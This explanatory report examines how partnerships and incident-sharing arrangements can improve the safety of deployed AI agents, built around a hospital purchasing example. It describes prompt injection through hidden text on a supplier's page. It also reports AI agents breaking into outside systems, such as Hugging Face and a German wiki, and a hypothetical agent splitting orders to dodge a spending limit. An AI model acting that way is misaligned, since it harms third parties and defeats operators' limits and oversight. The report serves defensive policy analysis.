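# How multi-party partnerships contribute to the safety and security of deployed AI agents

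## AI agents and the parties who share responsibility for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human supervision, using tools to take actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ordinary chatbots. The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it the tools, memory and permissions it needs to act, so that it can place an order with a supplier, for example, rather than only recommend one.

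Several organisations usually help build and run an AI agent. A developer trains the model, other companies may write the harness and the tools, and a deployer uses the agent in its own business. The agent then acts on websites and accounts belonging to people who had no part in building it. Companies and governments have responded by forming partnerships, meaning standing arrangements in which independent organisations exchange information, access, labour or commitments for a common purpose. Members might warn each other about failures, test agents together or agree on technical standards. How much a partnership can improve safety and security depends on who controls which part of an agent's work.

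### One purchase, step by step

For example, a hospital might use an AI agent to reorder surgical gloves. The hospital is the deployer. Its staff give the agent a login to the hospital's purchasing account and a standing instruction to keep four weeks of gloves in stock, buy from the cheapest approved supplier, and ask a person before spending more than £5,000.

The harness sends this instruction to the model with a list of available tools. The model only produces text. If the text is a request to open a supplier's web page, the harness opens the page and passes its contents back to the model, which produces the next request. The developer shaped the model's responses through training, long before the hospital wrote its rules. The harness maker determines which requests can go straight through and which can be held for a person's approval. The supplier, which may have no relationship with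 either company, controls the page's contents.

Next the agent calls an ordering tool. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024. The agent connects to small programs called servers, each offering one or more tools. A server on someone's own computer runs with that person's permissions, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out, so an ordering tool on a purchasing clerk's machine may be able to do whatever the clerk can do. Almost anyone could have written the server. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) lists AI developers, software companies, a bank and open-source programmers among the publishers.

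The order then reaches the supplier's sales system and the payment reaches a bank, and either can turn it down. Governments control none of these steps directly. They decide who must answer for each one, and some of them test the models. Every party sees only part of the purchase:

| Step | Who controls it | What that party may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal, spending limit and logins | Deployer (the hospital) | How the model behaves in other settings, and why |
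| Producing the next request | Developer, through training | The hospital's rules and accounts |
| Passing on or holding back the request | Harness maker, within the deployer's settings | Flaws inside the model |
| Supplying the web page | Outside party (the supplier) | That the reader is an agent |
| Placing the order | Tool maker | The instruction behind the order |
| Accepting the order and payment | Supplier and bank | Whether a person approved it |

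Products differ in how the parties divide the work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI makes both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a product for building agents that runs only on OpenAI's models. Its customers configure the agents themselves but cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the agents. People outside these arrangements often have the least information. For 21 of the 30 agents, the Index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six agents identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

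Legal categories follow this division of labour only roughly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system that uses the model, and the deployer. But according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), one chain can contain several deployers working in sequence or in parallel, and no single entity controls the whole chain. Researchers face the same difficulty when they assign responsibility after the fact. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders had to name the component that failed, or through which the harm occurred, before they could name its supplier. If the hospital's agent ordered 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100, that component might be the model, the ordering tool or a setting that the hospital got wrong, and each points to a different organisation.

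### How widely organisations use agents

Nobody has a reliable count of agents in use, so researchers count related things instead. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counted MCP tools and found that public repositories held about 4,900 in January 2025 and 177,436 by February 2026. Monthly downloads of the servers that offer these tools rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, overtaking tools that only read or analyse. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

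These figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of the amount of use. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent ever used it, and Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The count also leaves out private tools and many that run on remote machines. A hospital's purchasing agent is still an unusual case in this data, because software development accounts for about 90% of the downloads. Stein warns that much of the activity may be developers trying tools out.

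Survey estimates of agent use inside companies depend heavily on the question asked. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, found in November 2026 that 89% of large US companies used agentic AI in some form, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently.

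In March 2026, Banco Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the payment as an example of how quickly agents are reaching higher-stakes work. Consumers are adopting agents as well. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) report that Muse, the agent system Meta released in September, had over four million users.

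### Safety, security and control incidents

If the agent misreads the page and buys the wrong size of gloves, or splits a large order in two to stay under the £5,000 limit, the hospital has a safety problem, because the agent did harm that nobody told it to do. If a criminal steals the agent's login, or an employee uses the agent to buy things for himself, the hospital has a security problem, because someone has attacked or misused the system. Both kinds of failure have happened. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases by mistake, and criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

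Prompt injection falls on the border between safety and security. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Suppose the supplier's page contains hidden text directing the payment to a different account, and the agent complies. This is a security event because there is an attacker, but the attacker need not have broken into anything at the hospital. The model treated information as an order, which is a fault in its behaviour, and the hospital's permissions allowed that fault to cause a loss. A security team looking for intruders and a safety team looking for bad behaviour would each find only part of the explanation.

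Not all official bodies group incidents the same way. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026, puts attacks on AI in one workstream and both misuse and malfunction in another. The employee's fraud would then be in the same workstream as the agent's own mistakes. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a practical reason for this grouping: a technically secure system can still cause harm, and a response plan written for break-ins may not fit.

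In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a definition that depends on who gave the instruction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator imposed, either to define the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the operator. The document is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which has been the US government's term for AI in general since autumn 2026 and implies no particular level of ability.)

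Splitting the glove order could therefore be a control incident. Obeying the hidden text on the supplier's page would not be one, because the agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

A near miss is an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. If the approval check on the hospital's agent had been switched off for a week in which no order exceeded £5,000, that would probably qualify.

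A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in two respects. First, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being directed to, but a control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of physical equipment. Second, events that stop short of harm are classified differently. US law counts an imminent threat to a system as a cybersecurity incident. Under the October definitions, an imminent risk of a control incident is instead a near miss, as is a risk that was merely foreseeable, so an organisation that follows these definitions has more to record.

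The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for affected companies. The agencies have a reasonable case for the exclusion, since an agent that obeys an attacker and an agent that oversteps on its own need different fixes. But a deployer often cannot tell the two apart at first. When the hospital notices a payment to a strange account, it does not know whether the page was hostile. To find out, someone needs the page as it was at the time, the harness's record of what the model read, and the tool's record of what it did. Three different organisations may hold these.

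### Five kinds of partnership

In a peer exchange, organisations that do similar work tell each other about failures and attacks as they learn of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, runs one. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from the May workshop, describes such sharing as continuous and running in several directions. Incident reporting, by contrast, means formally notifying a designated authority.

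A bilateral testing agreement gives an outside tester access that ordinary customers lack. For instance, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that UK AISI has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in configurations that neither company sells. The tester learns a lot about one developer's models but usually little about how a customer such as a hospital has set up its agent.

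Standards bodies bring many organisations together to agree on how components should connect or what counts as good practice. Non-members can also follow what they agree. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the October practices before publication, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

A public-private clearinghouse is a central office that takes in reports from companies and government agencies, works out what they have in common and sends warnings back. The October practices call for organisations to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre (CAISSI) and the NSA. This would supply a clearinghouse with reports, but the hospital would benefit only from the warnings sent back.

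A joint investigation starts in response to a particular event, but it goes faster if the parties have agreed on terms beforehand. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* mentions the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent breached the AI company Hugging Face. The attacking agents had run at one company and the damage was at another, so neither company's logs alone could be expected to cover the whole event.

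A partnership differs from a supplier contract because it can include organisations that buy nothing from each other. A contract sets duties between a buyer and a seller. Those duties can be useful, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop wanted stronger clauses on incident notices and vendor responsibilities. But the hospital's contract with its harness maker places no duty on the glove supplier or on the other hospitals that use the same ordering tool.

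The state can compel compliance with regulation, whereas members of a partnership join by choice and can generally leave. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers of the most expensive models to carry out testing and audits and to have processes for reporting. Regulation and partnerships often coexist. The October practices include a reminder of organisations' legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but the rest is voluntary.

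### The case for working jointly

The argument for partnerships is that joint work can prevent harm that separate work cannot. Evidence of how agents fail is scattered among organisations. Deployers use the same models and tools, so a failure at one is likely to recur at another, and one organisation's lapse can also harm others. The article on the OECD's site goes further, saying that no single country, company or institution can adequately address AI's security challenges alone. It gives its authors' view, not the OECD's, and mostly asserts the point.

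The claim that evidence is scattered is the best supported. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps and the customer keeps the logs of the accounts it touched, as the TechRadar piece notes. Matias and Zhang add the case of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers of these models can't see incidents on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole deployment chain. Lost records are also hard to replace, because an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. However, evidence is more scattered for some agents than for others. OpenAI can see much more of what ChatGPT Agent does than HubSpot can see of its customers' agents. A better contract could also bring some of the missing records together without a partnership.

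Agents also share components. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, and 20 of the 30 support MCP. Stein argues that an alignment failure in a widely used model would reach every agent built on it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that popular tool servers make attractive targets, while obscure ones get very little security scrutiny. The harm from a shared fault depends on what each agent can do. If a model obeys hidden text, the result will be a bad summary if the agent can only read, and a lost payment if it can spend. There is also still little evidence that attacks carry over from one model to another, as the article on the OECD's site acknowledges.

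The most vivid evidence is of harm to outsiders, though it comes mainly from laboratories rather than deployment. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation, according to the TechRadar piece, and about half reached an outside party. Its author, who works for a security vendor, adds other documented cases and puts the total at most likely over 80. Disclosed cases may not be typical, but even a handful would show that such harm occurs. However, harm to outsiders is also the classic reason for liability law and regulation, because a company that does not bear the consequences of its own lapses has a weak motive to join a partnership.

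### Could a competent developer do most of this alone?

This is the most serious objection, and the shared use of models strengthens it. If nearly every agent runs on one of three model families, three developers can affect nearly every agent by improving their own models. A developer that also makes the harness can improve more of the agent. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that concentration may simplify evaluation, since evaluators can focus on a handful of models. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some fixes, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably in the model itself than through overlapping safeguards in every downstream product.

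Much of the glove example supports the objection. The developer can train its model to resist instructions in web pages, the harness maker can hold every payment to a new account until a person approves it, and the hospital can lower the spending limit immediately. None of them needs a partnership to do this, and any of these measures might have prevented the loss.

The objection is weaker when the danger comes from the combination of parts. *Regulating AI Agents* also argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model operates with particular tools in a particular setting. Thorough testing before release does not remove this limit, because the ordering tool may not exist yet. A developer also cannot withdraw someone else's faulty tool or recover a payment from someone else's bank. Even a careful hospital cannot tell from its own records whether the same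 page has misled five other buyers.

The general argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. Competent organisations working separately can probably prevent a large share of agent failures, and this work should come first because it is quicker and needs nobody's agreement. Partnerships have a distinct role where the warning signs are spread across several organisations or the repair needs more than one of them to act. Even there, the argument shows that pooled evidence would be useful but leaves open whether the organisations holding it will share it.

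## Sharing information about incidents and near misses

Suppose the hospital discovers that its purchasing agent has paid an unknown account. Staff freeze the agent's login and ask the bank to stop the payment, which is incident response. They may also be legally required to notify a regulator, which is incident reporting. If they tell other hospitals what happened so that those hospitals can check their own agents, they are sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for the May 2026 NIST workshop distinguish these three activities. Response happens in real time and aims to contain and repair the damage. Reporting follows within a set period and helps an authority oversee the field. Sharing is meant to help people learn from incidents and prevent them.

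These activities can interfere with each other. In a longer issue brief with the same title as the slides, the Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties, and that tight deadlines can force companies to report an incident before anyone knows its cause. The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit most near misses better than formal reporting does. That view is convenient for its members, the large developers that would have to file the formal reports. It is still reasonable, because near misses are numerous and often ambiguous, and an authority that received all of them might overlook the serious ones. However, a voluntary channel receives only what its members choose to send.

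Most near misses go unreported without a channel for sharing them, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. Even some successful intrusions stay private. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026, and the company knew but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it in September, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. Later that month, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases, along with six examples, the oldest from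 October 2025.

### Why the system for software flaws fits agents badly

Software companies already have a well-tested way of warning each other about flaws in their programs. When someone finds one, an authorised body gives it a number on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The program's maker then issues a patch, which is corrected code. Anyone who runs the program can look up the number, check whether their version has the flaw, and install the patch. This works because the flaw is in particular versions of the code and behaves in much the same way wherever that code runs.

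An agent's failure may have no fixed location and may not happen every time. When a model finds and uses access it should not have, Krell says, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. If the hospital's agent splits a large order to stay under its spending limit in 5% of runs, a second hospital that repeats the order 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the fault (0.95²⁰) and could wrongly conclude that its agent is safe. It would need 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The failure rate might also change with the wording of the hospital's instructions, the model version or the available tools.

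The available fixes are also less complete. The developer can train the model further, which may make order-splitting rarer without ending it. The hospital can require a person to approve every order, which limits the damage but leaves the fault in place. Neither gives other hospitals a simple way to check that the problem is fixed.

Other agent failures come from conventional software flaws. Münch, in *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise*, argues that most vulnerabilities in agent systems are of this kind, though they occur in new types of component. If the ordering tool has faulty code, the flaw can go on the CVE list and the tool's maker can patch it, but something else has to handle the model's tendency to split orders. Münch writes for Mondoo, which sells security software, but the distinction is sound.

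Researchers have begun to build alternatives. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes standard flaw reports that users would send to a coordination centre, which would pass them to every affected organisation in the supply chain. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a reporting system. Its makers tried their ideas with hundreds of volunteer testers at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Both projects mainly serve outsiders who find a flaw and don't know whom to tell. A hospital that has suffered a loss, by contrast, knows what an agent did in real use and which of its own precautions failed.

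### From one hospital's logs to advice for others

The hospital needs to save the evidence quickly. In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of AIUC, which insures AI agents, recommend saving the web pages and files that the agent read, since their owners may change or delete them. They also recommend saving logs of the tools it used, the actions it took and the text it produced. A similar list for SAFE, a proposed exchange for AI incidents, also includes the agent's identity, permissions and credentials, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

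Next, the hospital should record the exact version of the model and the harness, along with the standing instructions and settings, so that other hospitals can tell whether they run the same agent. Because failures vary from run to run, the hospital should also report how many times the agent failed and in how many attempts, such as "three times in 400 orders" rather than "sometimes".

The record should then identify the safeguard that should have prevented the payment. Perhaps the approval check was switched off, or a clerk approved the payment without reading it. The AIUC founders suggest asking whether earlier tests had flagged the behaviour, whether monitoring caught it, and how people responded to any warning. This part of the record may apply most widely, because a hospital with a different model and supplier can still have the same weak approval check.

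The hospital removes passwords, personal data and its own name from the copy it will share, and keeps the original. Even without the name, a rare ordering tool, a date and an unusual sum might identify the hospital to anyone in the industry. Some incidents are too distinctive to disguise, such as the one in which an agent took 17,600 actions over four and a half days to break into Hugging Face. But removing every identifying detail can also remove the details that explain what happened. One compromise is for a trusted analyst to question the hospital about the full record and remove the identifying details afterwards.

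The copy also needs a label saying who may see it. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and, where they need to know, its clients; a stricter version excludes the clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
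| Clear | Anyone |

One incident can lead to several documents with different labels. The hospital might send its detailed logs to two analysts labeled red, send a warning to users of the ordering tool labeled amber, and publish a general lesson labeled clear. The labels have no legal force of their own, so they protect the hospital only if the recipients respect them.

The exchange's analysts compare the record with others. If four hospitals report payments to strange accounts, and they use different models but the same ordering tool, the tool is the most likely cause. If they use different tools but the same model, the model is the more likely cause.

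Finally, the analysts send members practical advice. They might recommend requiring approval for all payments to new accounts, and supply a harmless test page that shows whether an agent obeys hidden text. Members run the test on their own agents and send back the results, along with reports of any advice that failed. Without this feedback, the analysts would not know whether their warnings helped.

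### Three channels

Three arrangements cover parts of this process:

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | CISA's AI playbook | SAFE proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | March 2025 | 2025 | Draft published August 2026 |
| Who can take part | Six large developers in the pilot | Companies that develop, provide or use AI, and governments | Developers, deployers, cloud and tool companies, researchers, infrastructure operators; governments as observers |
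| Content | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Agent incidents and certain near misses |
| Confidentiality | Members may use information only for listed safety and security purposes | Voluntary submission; the playbook explains what CISA may do with it | Confidential reports, followed by public summaries where appropriate |
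| Known output | Improvements claimed by the Forum, without figures | The playbook itself | A draft open for comment |

The Forum's agreement is the narrowest of the three. Public evidence suggests it is also the only one under which developers regularly exchange information about the most advanced models. Its pilot members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards, tests and monitoring. The Forum also built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

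In its issue brief, the Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms and helped produce resources against misuse. It gives no examples of the improvements and no count of the items shared. Some secrecy is understandable, but the Forum could publish totals, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, without revealing any weakness. Outsiders can currently confirm that the channel exists, but they cannot verify how useful it is.

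The Forum's exchange also leaves out most of the parties to the glove purchase, because the hospital, the maker of the ordering tool and the bank are not members. They could benefit indirectly from shared information about a weakness in the model, if the developer improves the model. Information about a badly designed approval check has no obvious route into the exchange or out of it. The Forum says it is working to admit other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but neither step would include ordinary deployers.

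The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for a broader audience, working with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. About 150 specialists contributed by talking through imagined incidents in two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The playbook explains how companies can share information through an existing channel and what CISA might do next, so an organization such as a hospital could use it now. CISA called it a living document that it would update regularly, but announced it before anyone had used the finished version, so the announcement contains no evidence of results.

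SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) comes closest to covering the whole purchase. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published the draft on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face brought direct experience as a victim, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems the month before.

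Members would have to report an AI system that enters a third party's systems without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. Axios quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An event would therefore be reportable even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule avoids the difficulty with the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which requires someone to work out whether an attacker directed the agent. Under SAFE, the victim can hear about the event before anyone has worked that out.

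Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers about a credible data exposure within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Staged deadlines make sense because a quick notice and a thorough one serve different needs. Some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know immediately, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

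SAFE does not appear to have begun operating. In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a current request for comments, and no launch seems to have been announced since. The software company GitLab joined the alliance in October, but GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) does not mention SAFE.

SAFE's membership may also be a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although their models had caused the incidents that preceded the proposal. SAFE could still learn about those models from companies that use them, but usually only the developer can tell whether a strange action reflects a known weakness and whether the next version will have it too.

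### How much pooling could save

Deployers might benefit from a working exchange because a single deployer can take a long time to encounter a rare failure. If a certain failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at any given deployer each month, a hospital that learns only from its own experience will wait an average of 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to see it.

Suppose 200 deployers share every case, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one in a given month. The chance that none of them has a case that month is 0.999^200, or about 0.819. The chance of at least one is therefore about 0.181, and the average wait is 1/0.181, or about 5.5 months. If deployers report only one case in ten, each one's monthly chance of reporting a case falls to 1 in 10,000, and the average wait for the first report rises to about 50 months.

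The same assumptions give a rough idea of the harm avoided over five years, if every member fixes the problem completely as soon as it hears of a case:

| Arrangement | Average wait for a first warning | Expected cases among 200 deployers in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 1,000 months for each deployer | About 12 |
| Members share every case | 5.5 months | About 1 |
| Members share one case in ten | 50 months | About 7 |

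Even poor reporting helps, but much less than good reporting would. Pooling incident reports matters most for rare failures. If a fault affected each deployer every three months, each would find it quickly on its own.

These numbers depend on assumptions that real deployers won't fully meet. The calculation assumes that every deployer faces the same risk and that their failures are independent. In practice, a developer might release a new model that makes many agents fail in the same week, and a warning would come too late for most of them. The calculation also assumes that the failure can happen to all 200 deployers. Stanford CRFM partly supports this, observing that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. But if only 50 of the deployers use the faulty component, the wait with full reporting rises from 5.5 months to about 20 months.

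Someone also has to recognise the failure. A duplicate order may look like a clerk's mistake, and a hospital that never suspects its agent won't report it. The one-in-ten example assumes that the unreported cases are random, but companies may be most reluctant to report the most embarrassing ones. The calculation also allows no time for investigation and assumes that members act on the reports they receive.

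It is therefore an estimate of what pooling could achieve for a rare, shared and recognisable failure. One real case suggests that such failures exist. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six, about one in 23,500, in which the model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These were cybersecurity tests without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the rate is a poor guide to how a purchasing agent would behave, but it shows how many runs an organisation may need before it meets a serious failure.

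### What companies disclose now

Public disclosures suggest that an exchange would have to make incident reports faster and more complete. Manifold Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents and gave the exact model and version in only 12%.

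Because the other 52 or so accounts omit the version, a hospital reading them could not be sure whether it was running the same agent. Manifold also found that 92% of the core details about agents' set-up, including their instructions and reasoning settings, were not fully available. So even a reader who knew the model would struggle to repeat the relevant test.

Manifold has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product that records what customers' agents do, and it advertises this record as a remedy for security teams that cannot see that activity (Manifold, 2026). Deciding whether a company has "fully" disclosed a cause also takes judgement. The list contains only incidents that became public, so it omits any that companies kept secret or shared privately. A developer might have given the Frontier Model Forum every detail it withheld from the press.

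The 70 days are counted from the agent's first action, so they include both slow detection and slow disclosure. An exchange can speed up disclosure directly, but it can speed up detection only by telling members what to look for. Hal Lonas of the identity-verification company Trulioo told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepted that companies need some time to close the weakness.

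Other counts differ widely because they include different kinds of records. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes an archive linked to OrcaRouter, another commercial AI product, with 354 records up to 22 September 2026. Of these, 138 are incidents, and the rest are research, policy developments, vulnerabilities and threat reports. The archive confirms harm in 127 records and labels only 25 as cases of agents running out of control. A company could therefore use it to report 25, 127, 138 or 354 agent incidents. None of these figures measures how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many agents were running. OpenAI likewise said that its own six cases were not evidence of frequency.

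There is no agreed standard for what such accounts should contain, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released its framework. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, each company decides which cases to publish and which details to omit.

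### What aviation and cybersecurity can teach

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for SAFE. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, roughly two million according to Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, NASA removes the reporter's identity before a report enters the database and has never had a breach of anyone's identity. Both sources are material from technology vendors. NASA studies safety but does not license pilots. The regulator that licenses them normally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules.

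SAFE would copy the confidentiality but not this legal protection. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", so the logs a company preserves might become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback on the draft and that people wanted to share, but no member had yet had to hand over a damaging record.

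Another difference is that aviation's reports come mostly from individuals, who may want to describe a danger even when their employer would rather they did not, whereas SAFE's would come from organisations, after managers and lawyers had read them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine existing systems in safety-critical industries and treats who submits reports, who receives them and whether reporters stay anonymous as separate design decisions. An exchange for agents could accept reports from individual engineers, as NASA does from pilots. OpenAI already lets employees flag possible incidents, but those reports go to the company's own safety teams.

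Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the harness to a flight recorder because it can record everything the agent does. The comparison is helpful but combines two parts of aviation safety. Accident investigators read flight recorders, while NASA's system depends mainly on people writing down what happened. An exchange for agents needs both logs and written reports. For example, a harness log can show that the agent split an order, but only the purchasing clerk may know that the approval check had been off since Monday because it kept freezing.

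Pilots also usually know when they have had a near miss, but the operators of agents may not. The oldest incident that Anthropic found dated from April 2026, and the company discovered it only in July, by searching old records.

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, because companies share information about hostile attacks as well as mistakes. Banks, hospitals, power companies and other organizations have run such exchanges for years, some since the late 1990s. Good measurements of their effect are scarce, because prevented attacks are much harder to count than members or warnings sent. Comparing members with other companies can also mislead, since members may have had better security before joining and may detect more attacks afterwards, which makes them look less safe. A convincing study would follow one warning through many companies and check whether those that acted on it sooner fared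 better.

Insurers could help because they record losses at many companies. The AIUC founders mention CyberAcuView, through which insurers pool data on cyber risks, and suggest that claims could show which safeguards work for agents. Claims data would be better evidence than a count of warnings, though insurers see only the losses their customers claim for.

The clearest example of sharing that changed what another company did comes from AI itself. According to Mondaq's account, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic then began reviewing its own tests and published three incidents nine days later. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic could plausibly have found the incidents much later, or never. Both companies belonged to the Forum's private exchange, but this disclosure was public. Private messages may also have helped, but nobody has published any.

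A warning can also fail because the people who receive it don't act on it. In September 2025 the makers of Flowise, a popular program for building agents, released a fix for a flaw with the highest possible severity score. Münch reports that more than 12,000 copies of the program were still unpatched seven months later. Most warnings about agent behaviour give operators less to act on than this one, which came with a public identifier and a free fix.

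### Could sharing help attackers?

A report that explains how to deceive an agent may teach a criminal to do it. The danger is greater for agents than for ordinary software because a weakness in a model's behaviour may have no patch, so a method could keep working for months after every member has read about it. An exchange with two hundred deployers would encounter a rare failure much sooner than one with six developers, but its members would be much harder to vet and a document could leak from more places.

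Keeping a weakness secret protects people only while attackers don't know about it, and attackers often know first. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites an estimate from Google's M-Trends 2026 report that attackers begin exploiting software flaws, on average, seven days before a patch is available. The estimate concerns conventional software, but it means that secrecy will often leave defenders uninformed without hindering attackers much.

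It is better to share different details with different people. Other hospitals need to know which safeguard failed, which versions of the agent are vulnerable and which setting to change, but they rarely need the exact text that deceived the agent. The developer needs that text to reproduce the fault and can receive it under a red label. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told IT Brew that he recommends a similar order, in which a company may warn a product's users before it tells the public.

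Many agent failures also contain nothing for an attacker to copy. If the hospital's agent split an order on its own initiative, other hospitals can learn from the account to check the total of their orders as well as the size of each one, and the account is of little use to a criminal. The case for restricting details is strongest for prompt injection and other deliberate attacks, but even then an exchange can send a warning such as "hold payments to new accounts until Friday" without explaining the attack.

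## Reporting to governments and investigating incidents jointly

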